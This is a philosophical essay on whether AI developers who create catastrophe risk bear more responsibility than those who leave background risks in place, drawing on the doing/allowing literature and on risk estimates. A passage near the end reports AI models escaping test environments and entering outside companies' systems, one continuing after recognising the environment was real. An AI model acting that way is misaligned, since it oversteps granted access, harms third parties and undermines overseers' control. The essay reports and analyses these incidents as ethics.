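# Creating AI risk and failing to prevent other risks: whether the moral difference matters

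## The question, and one set of numbers to test it on

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause a catastrophe that kills most people alive. It might also make other catastrophes less likely, by helping governments avoid wars or contain pandemics, and it might cure diseases that kill millions of people every year. Most discussion of these prospects is about whether building advanced AI would make people safer overall. A further moral question is whether the answer settles what developers may do. Many people believe that killing is worse than letting die. If they are right, those who create a new danger may bear more responsibility than those who leave existing dangers in place, even if the existing dangers are greater.

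In February 2026 the computer scientist Stuart Russell accused governments of letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (quoted in Bove, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, 2026). The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects this comparison in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) and likens humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live for some months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up over time. Surgery carries a much larger risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds the patient gains many years in better health. Bostrom argues that a safe world without AI is not an option, because about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and humanity also faces a continuing risk of extinction, which he expects to grow as other powerful technologies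 arrive.

Part of this disagreement is about facts. Russian roulette offers its victims nothing, whereas an operation offers the patient a longer life, and an estimate of the danger from AI is incomplete if it leaves out the dangers that AI might remove. But someone on Russell's side could accept every probability Bostrom might propose and still object. The surgeon did not cause the patient's heart disease, and the people building AI did not cause ageing or asteroids, but they would have caused a catastrophe from AI. (Surgeons also create new dangers for their patients, but the patients have normally agreed to them.) The moral question that remains is whether it matters who causes the danger, or only how much danger there is.

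### The terms of the dispute

People in this debate use "advanced AI" to mean systems that match or surpass the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. "Superintelligence" usually means systems well beyond that point. Much of the worry concerns misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend and is capable enough that they cannot correct or stop it. AI could also contribute to a catastrophe by doing exactly what malicious operators want, or as a side effect, for instance by upsetting the balance between nuclear powers. In the moral question, a catastrophe is an event that kills all or most people now alive.

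Background risk is the danger people face if nobody builds advanced AI. Natural hazards such as asteroid impacts probably add very little to it in any one century, given how long humanity has survived them. More of it comes from existing technologies, above all nuclear weapons and the means of engineering new pathogens, though the word "background" fits these less well because people made them too. The rest is ordinary ageing and disease, which kill far more people than the other two but are not a catastrophe in the same sense, because people die of them one at a time and at different ages, while others are born and societies carry on.

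Two families of moral theory differ on whether it matters who creates a danger. Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong only because of how good or bad their outcomes are. A consequentialist asks whether the world in which someone builds AI is better than the world in which nobody does. Deontology is the family of views on which some acts, such as killing, can be wrong even when they lead to the better outcome. Deontologists can still think outcomes matter. A deontologist could agree that the world with AI would be safer and still deny that developers may put everyone's life at risk to reach it.

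### A running example

It is hard to see what these theories disagree about without numbers. These are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose building advanced AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe (*a*), and the background risk is 10% without AI (*b*) and 2% once AI has succeeded (*c*). All three cover the same period and, for now, exclude ordinary ageing and disease.

If nobody builds AI, the chance of catastrophe is simply *b*. If somebody does, there are two ways for things to go wrong. AI may cause the catastrophe itself, with probability *a*. Or AI may succeed, with probability 1 − *a*, and one of the remaining background dangers may strike anyway, with probability *c*. The total is

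*a* + (1 − *a*)*c* = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069,

or 6.9%, against 10% without AI. Setting one total against the other in this way is a competing-risks comparison.

Someone who treats a death from AI and a death from the background dangers exactly alike will favour building whenever *a* + (1 − *a*)*c* is less than *b*. Rearranging gives a neutral rule:

build if *a* < (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

With *b* at 10% and *c* at 2%, the limit is 0.08/0.98, or about 8.2%, and the assumed 5% is below it. The limit rises with the share of the background risk that AI would remove, from zero if AI would remove none of it (*c* = *b*) to *b* if AI would remove all of it (*c* = 0). So even under the neutral rule, nobody should accept a risk from AI greater than the risk they would face without it.

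The same comparison can be made in expected deaths. For simplicity, we assume a population of eight billion and a catastrophe that kills everyone. The expected deaths from each kind of catastrophe are then its probability times the population.

| | If nobody builds AI | If somebody builds AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths that AI causes | 0 | 400 million |
| Expected deaths from background risk | 800 million | 152 million |
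| Total | 800 million | 552 million |

These figures are averages over possible outcomes, not forecasts, since in every outcome of the example either everybody dies or nobody does. Building AI removes 648 million expected deaths from the background row and adds 400 million to the row above it. Under the neutral rule, the net reduction of 248 million expected deaths settles the question in favor of building AI.

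Including ordinary mortality changes the comparison greatly. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, so thirteen years of ordinary deaths outnumber the 800 million expected deaths in the example. Over a long enough period everyone now alive will die, which makes *b* equal to 100%. The neutral rule's limit is then also 100%, so if AI could abolish ageing and keep *c* below 100%, the rule would permit building it at any risk short of certain doom. This strange result arises because the rule gives the death of a ninety-year-old in 2060 the same weight as the death of a child tomorrow. It is more sensible to count years of life, as Bostrom does in a model where success raises average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400.

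How far ordinary mortality should shift the comparison depends on whether AI would really do anything like that. In the summer of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys experts and forecasters, asked about American life expectancy. The median expert in its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* expected 85 years in 2100 if AI progresses slowly and 95 if it progresses rapidly. Ten extra years by the end of the century is nowhere near Bostrom's 1,400, though the two figures measure different things. The experts were forecasting what life expectancy at birth will be in one country, whereas Bostrom's figure is for remaining years of life and rests on an assumption about what a successful superintelligence could do. On the experts' forecast, everybody now alive dies on either path, most of them somewhat later if AI progresses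 rapidly. For these reasons the running example leaves ordinary mortality out, and anyone whose argument relies on it has to say so.

### How far published estimates disagree

Published estimates of the real *a* and *b* differ widely. The best-known set is in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6. Stern (2023), in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, described that figure as influential. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* reports that Ord gave "unaligned" AI a 1 in 10 chance of causing such a catastrophe, and nuclear war and climate change about 1 in 1,000 each. He assigned much of the rest to engineered pandemics and to vaguer groups of dangers, including "unforeseen" ones at about 1 in 30. If the risks are independent, a total of 1 in 6 leaves roughly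 7% for everything apart from AI.

If we used those figures in the running example, *a* would be larger than *b*, and the neutral rule would forbid building AI whatever the value of *c*. But Ord's figures don't closely match the quantities in the example. His existential catastrophes include a permanent collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia, which people might survive. His 1 in 10 for AI also allows for the possibility that nobody builds it, while *a* assumes that somebody does. According to the post on his estimates, it is also unclear whether "unaligned" covers malicious operators and honest mistakes. Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI gives a range of about 3% to 30%. The example's 8.2% limit is well inside that range. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) also updated his view of the background risks, judging that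 the risk from climate change was falling and that the risk of nuclear war had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

In surveys since Ord's book, estimates of the risk from AI vary greatly with who is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 of whom answered a question about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The example's 5% is not outlandish, but the mean is about double the example's limit. A Harvard audience that had chosen to attend an event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% on a similar question.

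The estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, described in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate short-range predictions) gave 9% and 1%. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a separate project with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. With the sceptics' figure, the neutral rule would favour building AI for even a small cut in background risk, but with the worried group's figure it would do so only if background risk were above 20%.

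More recent estimates have not closed the gap. The most useful here are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June 2026. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, a far lower threshold than the death of all or most people. The median expert gave AI a 2% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2100 if it progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, and a 10% chance if it comes to match or surpass the best humans by 2030. In the rapid case, the median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause was 15%. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in that case, compared with roughly 30% in the slow case. Some individual researchers give much higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving,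 formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. It also cites a press report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

The running example assumes that powerful AI lowers the overall risk, but the experts behind the institute's figures do not seem to expect this. In the slow case, a 2% risk from AI makes up about 30% of the total, which implies a total of around 7%, although dividing medians gives only a rough estimate. The total roughly doubles, to 15%, when AI progresses rapidly. The comparison is imperfect because slow progress does not mean that powerful AI is never built.

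That assumption isolates the moral question. If building AI made a catastrophe more likely overall, consequentialists would oppose it on grounds of risk alone, and deontologists would hardly need a special rule against causing harm to agree. The two views disagree when AI lowers the total risk but developers would cause part of the risk that remains. In the example, building AI reduces expected deaths from 800 million to 552 million. But developers would have caused 400 million of those 552 million deaths by building AI, whereas they would have failed to prevent the 800 million. The question is whether the 400 million should count the same as deaths that developers fail to prevent.

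## What separates doing harm from allowing it, and why it might matter

People who think the 400 million deaths should count for more usually rely on the general claim that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing equal harm. Philosophers call this the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, a name that Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, credits to Warren Quinn. Fiona Woollard, in her survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, illustrates it with a mountain rescue. You are driving two badly injured men to hospital when you see a third man trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. If you stop to free him, the two in your vehicle will die, so it seems permissible to drive on. Now suppose the boulder is blocking the road, and you can get through in time only by pushing it towards the trapped man. You would again save two people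 and one would die, but pushing the boulder seems wrong.

Philippa Foot, the British philosopher whose 1967 article on abortion began the modern debate, pointed out that hardly anyone thinks withholding money from Oxfam is as bad as murdering someone to get money for a winter coat. Woollard argues that without a distinction between doing and allowing harm, morality would be either much more permissive than we suppose, letting us kill to protect our own projects, or much more demanding, requiring constant sacrifices to save strangers.

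The distinction is harder to define exactly, and the definition affects how it applies to AI. Suppose one company trains and releases a dangerous system, another declines to build a system that might have cured several diseases, and a third switches off a system that has been protecting people, for example by detecting new pathogens before they spread. In each case, people die who would have lived if the company had chosen otherwise, and nobody else's decision comes between the company's choice and the deaths.

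### Starting a harm and failing to stop one

Foot distinguishes doing harm from allowing it by how a person relates to the sequence of events that leads to the harm. Someone does harm by starting the sequence, or by keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped. Someone merely allows harm by failing to stop a sequence that started independently, or by removing an obstacle that would have stopped it, which Foot called enabling. This distinction differs from the one between acting and not acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives her example of an actor who fails to turn up. He spoils the performance, and it would be odd to say he merely allowed it to be spoiled.

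On Foot's account, the company that releases a dangerous system does harm, because it starts the fatal sequence. The company that declines to build the medical system allows harm, because it did not start the diseases. The company that switches off the protective system removes an obstacle, so on the usual reading of Foot it also merely allows harm.

Quinn objected that people can allow a harm even if nothing was threatening the victim beforehand. In his example, a man who usually refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace rushes off one day to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies of cold. The man has let the neighbour die, though it seems wrong to say that the neighbour was already in danger. Woollard replies that it doesn't matter when the fatal sequence begins, as long as it is independent of the agent in the right way, though she admits that Foot never explained what the right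 way is. Her correction is useful for AI. If a company declines to build a system that would have stopped a pandemic ten years later, it only allows the deaths, even though no fatal sequence had begun when it made the decision.

In *Negation and Abstention*, Jonathan Bennett proposes a test based on all the ways a person could have moved at the time, rather than on sequences. He compares two stories in which a vehicle goes over a cliff. In Push, the vehicle is standing unbraked on a slope and somebody pushes it. Only a tiny proportion of the ways that person could have moved would have led to the crash, so they made it happen. In Stayback, the vehicle is already rolling, and somebody who could stop it by putting a rock in its path doesn't. Nearly all the ways that person could have moved would have led to the crash, so they allowed it. Because there are infinitely many ways of moving, Bennett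 compares how specific the movements are instead of counting them. If neither the movements that lead to the outcome nor those that don't form a much larger group, the test doesn't settle the case.

Very few of the movements open to a company's staff would release a dangerous model, and very few would produce a cure. Bennett's test therefore gives the same results as Foot's account for the first two companies. It gives the opposite result for the third, because most movements would have left the protective system running. If the system instead shut down every night unless somebody renewed it, most movements would let it lapse, and by Bennett's test the company would merely allow the deaths. The way the off switch works seems unlikely to matter much morally. Bennett would agree, since he thinks the distinction has no moral importance in itself.

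Bennett's test also has trouble with simpler cases. Suppose Henry is in a room full of fine metallic dust, and if he keeps still, the dust will settle, close a circuit and set off a bomb that kills Bill. Almost any movement would save Bill, so on Bennett's test Henry kills him by keeping still. Most people would say he lets Bill die. Bennett replies that people assume keeping still must be a way of allowing an outcome because it is so rarely the only way to produce one. He adds that the intuition weakens if Henry has to strain to keep still.

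A case from the philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder is more damaging to Bennett's test. An assassin called Sassan shoots Victor dead while a second assassin, Baxter, stands ready to shoot if Sassan hesitates. Most of the ways Sassan could have moved would have ended in Victor's death, so on Bennett's test he merely allowed it. But Sassan killed Victor, because he fired the fatal shot. For the same reason, a company whose system kills people has killed them even if a rival was about to release something just as dangerous.

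Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, avoids this problem with Sassan. On his account, people do harm when their most direct contribution to it is an action (positive agency), and allow harm when it is an inaction (negative agency). Sassan does harm because his most direct contribution is pulling the trigger, whatever Baxter would have done. Quinn's account also implies that people can do harm without moving. Suppose a man on a train, hurrying to save some people from drowning, sees someone tied to the track and chooses not to stop the train because he wants to arrive. Quinn thought the man kills that person, because he wants the train to keep going and so its movement counts as action on his behalf. If he had let it run on for a reason unrelated to arriving, and wouldn't have minded if somebody else had stopped it, he would only have let the person die.

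This matters for systems that act for long periods without supervision. If a company notices that its system is about to harm people and leaves it running to get the work finished, then on Quinn's account the company does the harm, even if no employee takes any action. Releasing a dangerous system is also positive agency, while declining to build a medical one is negative agency. Switching off the protective system is an action, so it seems to count as doing harm. Quinn said that his account might need amendments for withdrawals of help, but Woollard notes that he never explained them. He also didn't explain what makes something an action.

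### Removing a protection

In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), Jeff McMahan argues that removing a barrier to harm can count as either doing harm or allowing it. Suppose a person jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has set up. If the person's enemy pulls the net away, the enemy kills them. If the firefighter moves the net to catch two other people, he lets the first person die. In McMahan's view, removing a barrier merely allows harm if the person removing it also provided it and it either still needs their help or hasn't yet begun to work. Otherwise, removing it does harm. The firefighter's net meets these conditions because he provided it and it hasn't yet caught anyone.

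Critics suspect that the enemy's malice and the firefighter's good intentions are influencing our judgement. Woollard therefore changes the case so that a private citizen moves a net to save his wife, and a stranger dies. It still seems that he merely allows the death if the net is his own, but does harm if it is the stranger's. In her view, the difference depends on who owns the net.

Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, develops this idea into a general account. She calls a fact substantial if it can form part of a causal sequence, such as the fact that a boulder is rolling. Other facts, such as the fact that no wall stands in the boulder's way, are normally only background conditions. A person does harm if an unbroken chain of substantial facts connects their conduct to the harm. They merely allow it if the chain runs only through the absence of something they could have supplied.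 A company that releases a dangerous system is connected to the resulting deaths by what it does and what the system then does, while a company that declines to build the medical system is connected to the deaths that system would have prevented only by the absence of a cure.

In her test case, Bob has a snakebite and must get to hospital, so he drives away a car that is shielding Victor from a boulder. If the car is Bob's, he has only stopped his own property from protecting Victor, and he merely allows Victor's death. If the car is Victor's, Bob has removed protection that Victor had provided for himself, so the car's absence counts as part of the sequence and Bob does harm.

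McMahan and Woollard would often agree about the company that switches off its protective system. Both would say the company is withdrawing aid if the system runs on its own computers and needs its engineers every day. If hospitals bought the system and run it themselves, both would say that a company that shut it down remotely was harming their patients. They disagree when the system belongs to the company but has run for years without any help. Switching it off does harm by McMahan's conditions, because the system is working and sustains itself. Woollard discusses a similar case, in which the interest on somebody's savings has fed a poor village for over a year. She thinks the owner who takes the money back merely allows harm, though he may owe the villagers some notice.

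She makes an exception for barriers that are part of the threat. In most guns, pulling the trigger fires the bullet by removing a catch that holds back a spring. The catch belongs to the shooter, but it would be absurd to say that he merely lets the victim die. By the same reasoning, a company that removes the safeguards from its own dangerous system does harm, even though it owns the safeguards.

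| | Releasing a dangerous system | Declining to build a medical system | Switching off a protective system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot | Doing | Allowing | Allowing, on the usual reading |
| Bennett | Doing | Allowing | Doing, if most movements would leave it running |
| Quinn | Doing | Allowing | Doing |
| Woollard | Doing | Allowing | Depends on whose system it is |
| McMahan (barriers only) | – | – | Depends on who provided it, whether it needs their help and whether it has begun to work |

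Other philosophers put removing barriers in a category of its own. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland, for example, think people should give up more to avoid it than to avoid allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm. This disagreement doesn't affect the running example, because all the general accounts treat deaths from a released system as harm done, and deaths from dangers the company didn't create but failed to remove as harm allowed.

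A company that has released a dangerous system and could still recall it is a less clear case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a woman who has put poison in a teapot and can still warn the man who will drink from it. If she says nothing, she allows her earlier act to kill him, but she doesn't kill him a second time. The philosopher Jason Hanna thinks she must warn him even if she could use the time to save five strangers from drowning. But she may not drive over an innocent person to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea. So her duty to warn seems stronger than an ordinary duty to rescue and weaker than the duty not to kill. If that is right, a company has a stronger duty to recall its own dangerous system than to cure diseases it did not cause.

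### Why doing harm might be worse

Even a perfect account of the distinction wouldn't show that it matters. Quinn argues that it does by considering what would follow if it did not. Other people would then be permitted to kill you whenever they stood to gain more than you stood to lose. You would be safe when your loss was greater, but only because it was greater, and your wishes would have no special authority. In such a morality, Quinn wrote, a person's body would seem "to belong to the human community". He thought something is yours only if your say over it can override the greater needs of others.

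Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn's argument shows only that people need some kind of special protection, not that this protection should depend on the distinction between doing and allowing. His argument is also consistent with giving rights over the upper half of the body priority over rights over the lower half.

Woollard argues that your body is really yours only if you have protection against two kinds of intrusion. Others must not be free to damage it, and you must not have to put it at their service, whenever that would do more good. A driver who hits a pedestrian intrudes on her body in the first way. If morality required him to crash his car into a tree to save her from some other danger, her needs would intrude on him in the second way. A constraint against doing harm gives you the first protection, and permission to allow harm gives you the second. A rule that treated doing and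 allowing alike couldn't give you both. If it were just as wrong for others to allow harm to your body as to do it, your authority over your own body would extend to what they did with theirs.

This argument fits the first two companies well. The company that releases a dangerous system intrudes on everyone it endangers. A strict duty to build the medical system would put the working lives of the other company's engineers at the service of the sick. But both protections have limits. Woollard accepts that you may have to drive a heart attack victim to hospital even if it damages your car. She insists only that the protections must keep some force when lives are at stake, and she doesn't say how much.

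Her argument is also conditional, as she says. If our bodies genuinely belong to us, some version of the asymmetry is correct. A critic can reply that our bodies are ours only in a weaker sense, because people's lives usually go better when they control their own bodies. That would justify a general rule against harming people, but not necessarily a refusal to harm them when much more is at stake. To reject the asymmetry, critics have to give up the claim that our bodies genuinely belong to us, and some are willing to do so.

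### Objections to the asymmetry

The philosopher James Rachels, in *Killing and Starving to Death*, argues that letting people die is just as bad as killing them. His best-known argument compares two men who want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones enters the bathroom to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him to drown. Rachels thought Jones had behaved just as badly as Smith. If he was right, killing is no worse in itself than letting die, and ordinary killings are worse for other reasons, such as the killer's motives.

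Defenders have several replies. Scott Hill argues that the cases aren't exactly alike, because Smith had no opportunity to let the boy die. Someone who found the boy drowning and chose to kill him anyway would seem worse than either man. Frances Kamm thinks that if killing one of the men would bring the boy back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Shelly Kagan, a critic of the asymmetry, also says that Rachels's conclusion doesn't follow even if the two men are equally bad, because a factor that makes no difference in one setting may make a difference in another.

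Quinn's reply is the most useful for AI. He understood the asymmetry as a claim about how much justification a harm needs, so an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die can still be equally bad. The police need less justification than other people to enter your home without permission, but when they enter without justification, it is at least as bad as when anyone else does. Nothing justifies what Smith or Jones did, so the bathtub cases are little help with the dispute about AI, which is over whether large benefits could justify creating a danger.

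Bennett objects more generally that if somebody's movement leads to a death, it obviously cannot matter how many other movements would have had the same result. He thinks killing seems worse than letting die because it is usually easier to avoid. A company can avoid releasing a dangerous AI system by doing almost anything else, whereas building one that cures diseases takes years of work. So even Bennett could blame a company that releases the dangerous system more than one that fails to build the cure, but his reason would no longer apply if the cure were easy to produce. Woollard replies that the number of alternatives does matter, because a duty to do one specific thing takes away your freedom to use your body as you like, while a duty to avoid one specific thing leaves you most of that freedom.

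Kagan mainly attacks the attempt to find a distinction at all. He considers a series of tests and finds a counterexample to each. On one test, an agent does harm if the victim would have been better off had the agent never existed. But suppose a king's younger son wastes his inheritance and starves when his elder brother, the new king, refuses to feed him. The elder brother merely allows the death, yet the test counts him as a killer, because the younger one would have inherited the throne if he had never existed. On another test, an agent does harm if the harm would not have happened had the agent reacted differently. Someone who watches a woman drown instead of saving her then also counts as doing harm, and the distinction disappears. Woollard thinks tests of this kind fail because they assume that an agent's behaviour must make the difference to whether the harm happens. Sassan killed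 Victor even though his behaviour made no difference to whether Victor died. This explains many of the counterexamples, but it isn't yet a complete account of the distinction, and Kagan's challenge was to find one that both matches our judgements and matters morally.

There is also some reason to distrust these judgements. In an experiment published in 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two treatment plans for a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble. When it was described as 400 people dying, only 22% did, although the outcomes were the same. People seem to mind losing something more than failing to gain it, and some philosophers suspect that this explains the intuitions about doing and allowing. Similarly, people might react differently to AI in the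 running example if it were described as saving 248 million people than if it were described as killing 400 million.

Kamm replies with a case, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which everyone faces a loss. Poisonous snakes are about to overrun a town. You are driving five healthy people to get an antidote, and you can arrive in time only by running over a healthy person in the road. Doing so still seems wrong, even though the five would lose their lives just as the one would. The preference against losses is therefore unlikely to fully explain the intuition, but the case doesn't show that the intuition is correct.

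Suppose you must either kill one person to save two or let the two die. At the end of his article, McMahan found it hard to believe that how you act on that one occasion could matter more than the entire extra life that would be lost by letting the two die. The same doubt is much stronger in the running example, where refusing to build AI would mean a net loss of 248 million expected lives.

### One act that both endangers and saves

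Even if the asymmetry survives these objections, it wouldn't be enough to explain the cases people use to support it, as Kagan pointed out. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, explain his point with Foot's Rescue case. You are driving a jeep to the beach to save five people from the incoming tide. The only path that will get you there in time is narrow, and a woman walking on it cannot get out of the way. Most people think you must not drive over her, even though that is the only way to save the five.

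The obvious explanation, that killing her would be worse than letting the five die, is incomplete, because driving on would also save five lives and the doing/allowing asymmetry doesn't determine how much that counts. Suppose a death you allow counts as 1, a death you cause counts as *w*, and each life you save counts as *s* in favour of driving on. The asymmetry means that *w* is greater than 1, but the benefits still outweigh the harm whenever 5*s* is greater than *w*. If active help gained the same extra weight as active harm, *s* would equal *w*, and you should drive over her.

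The usual verdict also requires a harm–benefit asymmetry, meaning that reasons against harming people must be stronger than reasons to give others an equal benefit. The asymmetry must be fairly strong, because even if saving a life counts only as 1, *w* must be greater than 5 to rule out driving on.

MacAskill and Mogensen give a reason to think that doing good yourself doesn't carry extra weight. In their example, you have one vial of medicine. You can use it to save one person, or let somebody else use it to save five people you cannot reach. Clearly you should let the five be saved. If doing good yourself carried as much extra weight as doing harm yourself, you might have to save the one. They then argue that the two asymmetries together would forbid almost everything we do.

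Quinn's argument about ownership also supports a harm–benefit asymmetry, since he worried that others could kill you whenever they would gain more than you would lose. But people do not always object to killing one person to save five. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto another track, where it will kill one. Many people think this is permissible. Judith Jarvis Thomson, the American philosopher who devised this version, later decided that it was not, because few of us would turn the trolley onto ourselves. Kamm notes that if there were five people on each track, the bystander would have to leave the trolley alone. So turning it still needs a justification, even if saving more people can provide one. Building AI seems closer to Rescue, because the developers would create a new danger, as the driver of the jeep does, whereas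 the bystander redirects an existing one.

In the running example, building AI is therefore wrong only if the 400 million expected deaths it would cause outweigh the 648 million it would prevent. Showing that deaths the developers cause count for more than deaths they merely allow is not enough. Two differences from Rescue might also help the developers. The driver of the jeep is certain to kill someone, whereas the developers have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. And the woman on the path gains nothing from the rescue, while the people AI would endanger are the same people it might save.

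## Who does and who allows: developers, rivals, users and governments

In the examples so far, nobody else's decision came between the company's choice and the deaths. Real cases are unlikely to be so simple. A terrorist might use an AI system to design a pathogen, or the system might do something its makers had tried to prevent. A rival might have been about to release a similar system anyway, and a government could perhaps have stopped them both. Each possibility gives developers a reason to say they didn't do the harm, or that it shouldn't count fully against them.

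### When a user or a machine does the final harm

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed that lawyers and ordinary speakers usually trace a harm back only as far as the most recent free, deliberate and informed human act. If a chemist sells poison to a man who uses it to murder his wife, the husband killed her and the chemist only supplied the means. By the same reasoning, a terrorist who uses an AI system to make a weapon does the harm, and the developer enables it.

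This doesn't clear the developer. A chemist who knew what the husband was planning would share the blame for the murder. AI developers rarely know what a particular user is planning, but they can predict roughly what a large number of users will do. If a system has 100 million users and one in ten million wants to kill on a large scale, the developer has about ten such users.

AI companies don't claim that misuse is solely the user's responsibility. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary safety rules of the company that makes the Claude models, recommends that all developers be able to argue strongly that their products won't make users significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover anyone who steals a model and, for the most powerful systems, malicious employees, including the chief executive. This standard is much stricter than Hart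 and Honoré's rule, because a thief acts freely and deliberately.

In the running example, all 400 million expected deaths from AI counted as deaths that developers cause. If half of the 5% risk came from misuse, developers would cause only 200 million and enable the other 200 million. Someone who thinks enabling harm is worse than allowing it but less bad than doing it would judge the developers somewhat less harshly.

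A system that causes harm without anyone misusing it is a harder case, because it is unclear whether its behaviour could be a free, deliberate and informed act. Someone who sets a dog on a neighbour, or sends a small child to deliver a poisoned cake, does the harm himself, since neither the dog nor the child is responsible for it. If AI systems are like the dog, their developers do the harm. A misaligned system is more like a dog that bites even though its owner trained it to be gentle, which makes the owner less blameworthy but doesn't make anyone else responsible. If AI systems are responsible agents, the developer is more like the parent of a murderer, and few people would call the parent a killer. But developers, unlike parents, make thousands of copies of a system and rent them out. They also shape its aims through training, so they can't easily use those aims as an excuse.

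Minor cases of this kind became public in 2026. In July, OpenAI announced that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gone online and entered the systems of outside organisations (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests*, 2026). It disclosed a fourth case in September (Muncaster, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, 2026).

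Anthropic said it had told the models in the first three incidents that they had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the test machines online, which neither Anthropic nor the outside firm running the exercises knew. Anthropic found no evidence that any model had pursued a goal of its own. Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations* reports that Anthropic said the models had done what the test asked, in most cases while mistaken about whether the environment was real. Anthropic also said it was approaching the remedy as if it were solely responsible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading AI company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

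Anthropic's explanation bears mostly on how much blame it deserves. Not knowing about the misconfiguration partly excuses the company, but a driver who runs over a pedestrian he hasn't seen has still run her over. If the models had no goals of their own and were following the test's instructions, no other agent came between the company and the harm, as the terrorist does in cases of misuse. Failing to check the internet connection was an omission, but the unguarded threat came from the company's own test. So on most accounts of doing and allowing, Anthropic and its partner did this harm.

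The models' behaviour complicates this a little. One model continued after working out that it was probably inside a real company's systems, though in some runs it wrongly concluded that the testers had included the company on purpose. Another stopped once it recognised that the environment was real. If future systems understand such situations well and still choose to do harm, they might bear some of the responsibility. Their developers would still have to explain why they had built systems that could make that choice.

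### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

Developers could admit that they would be doing the harm but argue that somebody else would otherwise do more of it. Bernard Williams examined this kind of reasoning in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). In his example, Jim arrives in a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim declines, Pedro, one of the captain's men, will kill all twenty. The villagers beg Jim to accept.

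Utilitarians, who judge actions by how much they add to everyone's wellbeing, think Jim should obviously shoot. Williams thought he probably should, but not obviously. He rejected what he called negative responsibility, the idea that people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. If Jim refuses, Pedro kills the villagers, but Williams thought it misleading to say that Jim brings about their deaths through Pedro.

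Another of Williams's cases is closer to AI. George, an unemployed chemist, could have a job researching chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such research, but if he declines, the job will go to a man who would do it more zealously. Utilitarians would tell George to take the job, and Williams doubted that this could be right.

Suppose a rival is going to build advanced AI with a 7% risk of catastrophe, and you could build it instead with a 5% risk. Leaving background risk aside, a consequentialist credits you with reducing the risk by two percentage points, which prevents 160 million expected deaths. A deontologist may hold you responsible for all five points, or 400 million expected deaths, because you would be the one causing them. The rival's plans don't change this, just as Sassan still killed Victor even though the second assassin was ready to shoot.

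Building can still be right even if you are held responsible for causing the 5% risk. If a death you cause counts *w* times as much as one you allow, building is better when 5*w* is less than 7, or *w* is below 1.4. Deontologists also have a reason to be more lenient here than in Foot's Rescue case, where the woman on the path was in no danger until the jeep arrived. The people you would expose to a 5% risk would otherwise face a 7% risk, so they are like the villager Jim shoots, who was going to die anyway.

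However, Jim knows that Pedro will shoot if Jim refuses and stop if Jim accepts, whereas developers don't know what their rivals will do. If the rival will build only with probability *q*, your 5% is an improvement only when 7*q* is greater than 5, so *q* must be above about 71%. The rival may well carry on after you have built your system, and then your risk comes on top of the rival's. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the systems causes a catastrophe is 1 − (0.95 × 0.93), or 11.65%.

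| Who builds | Chance that AI causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% |
| The rival only | 7% |
| You only | 5% |
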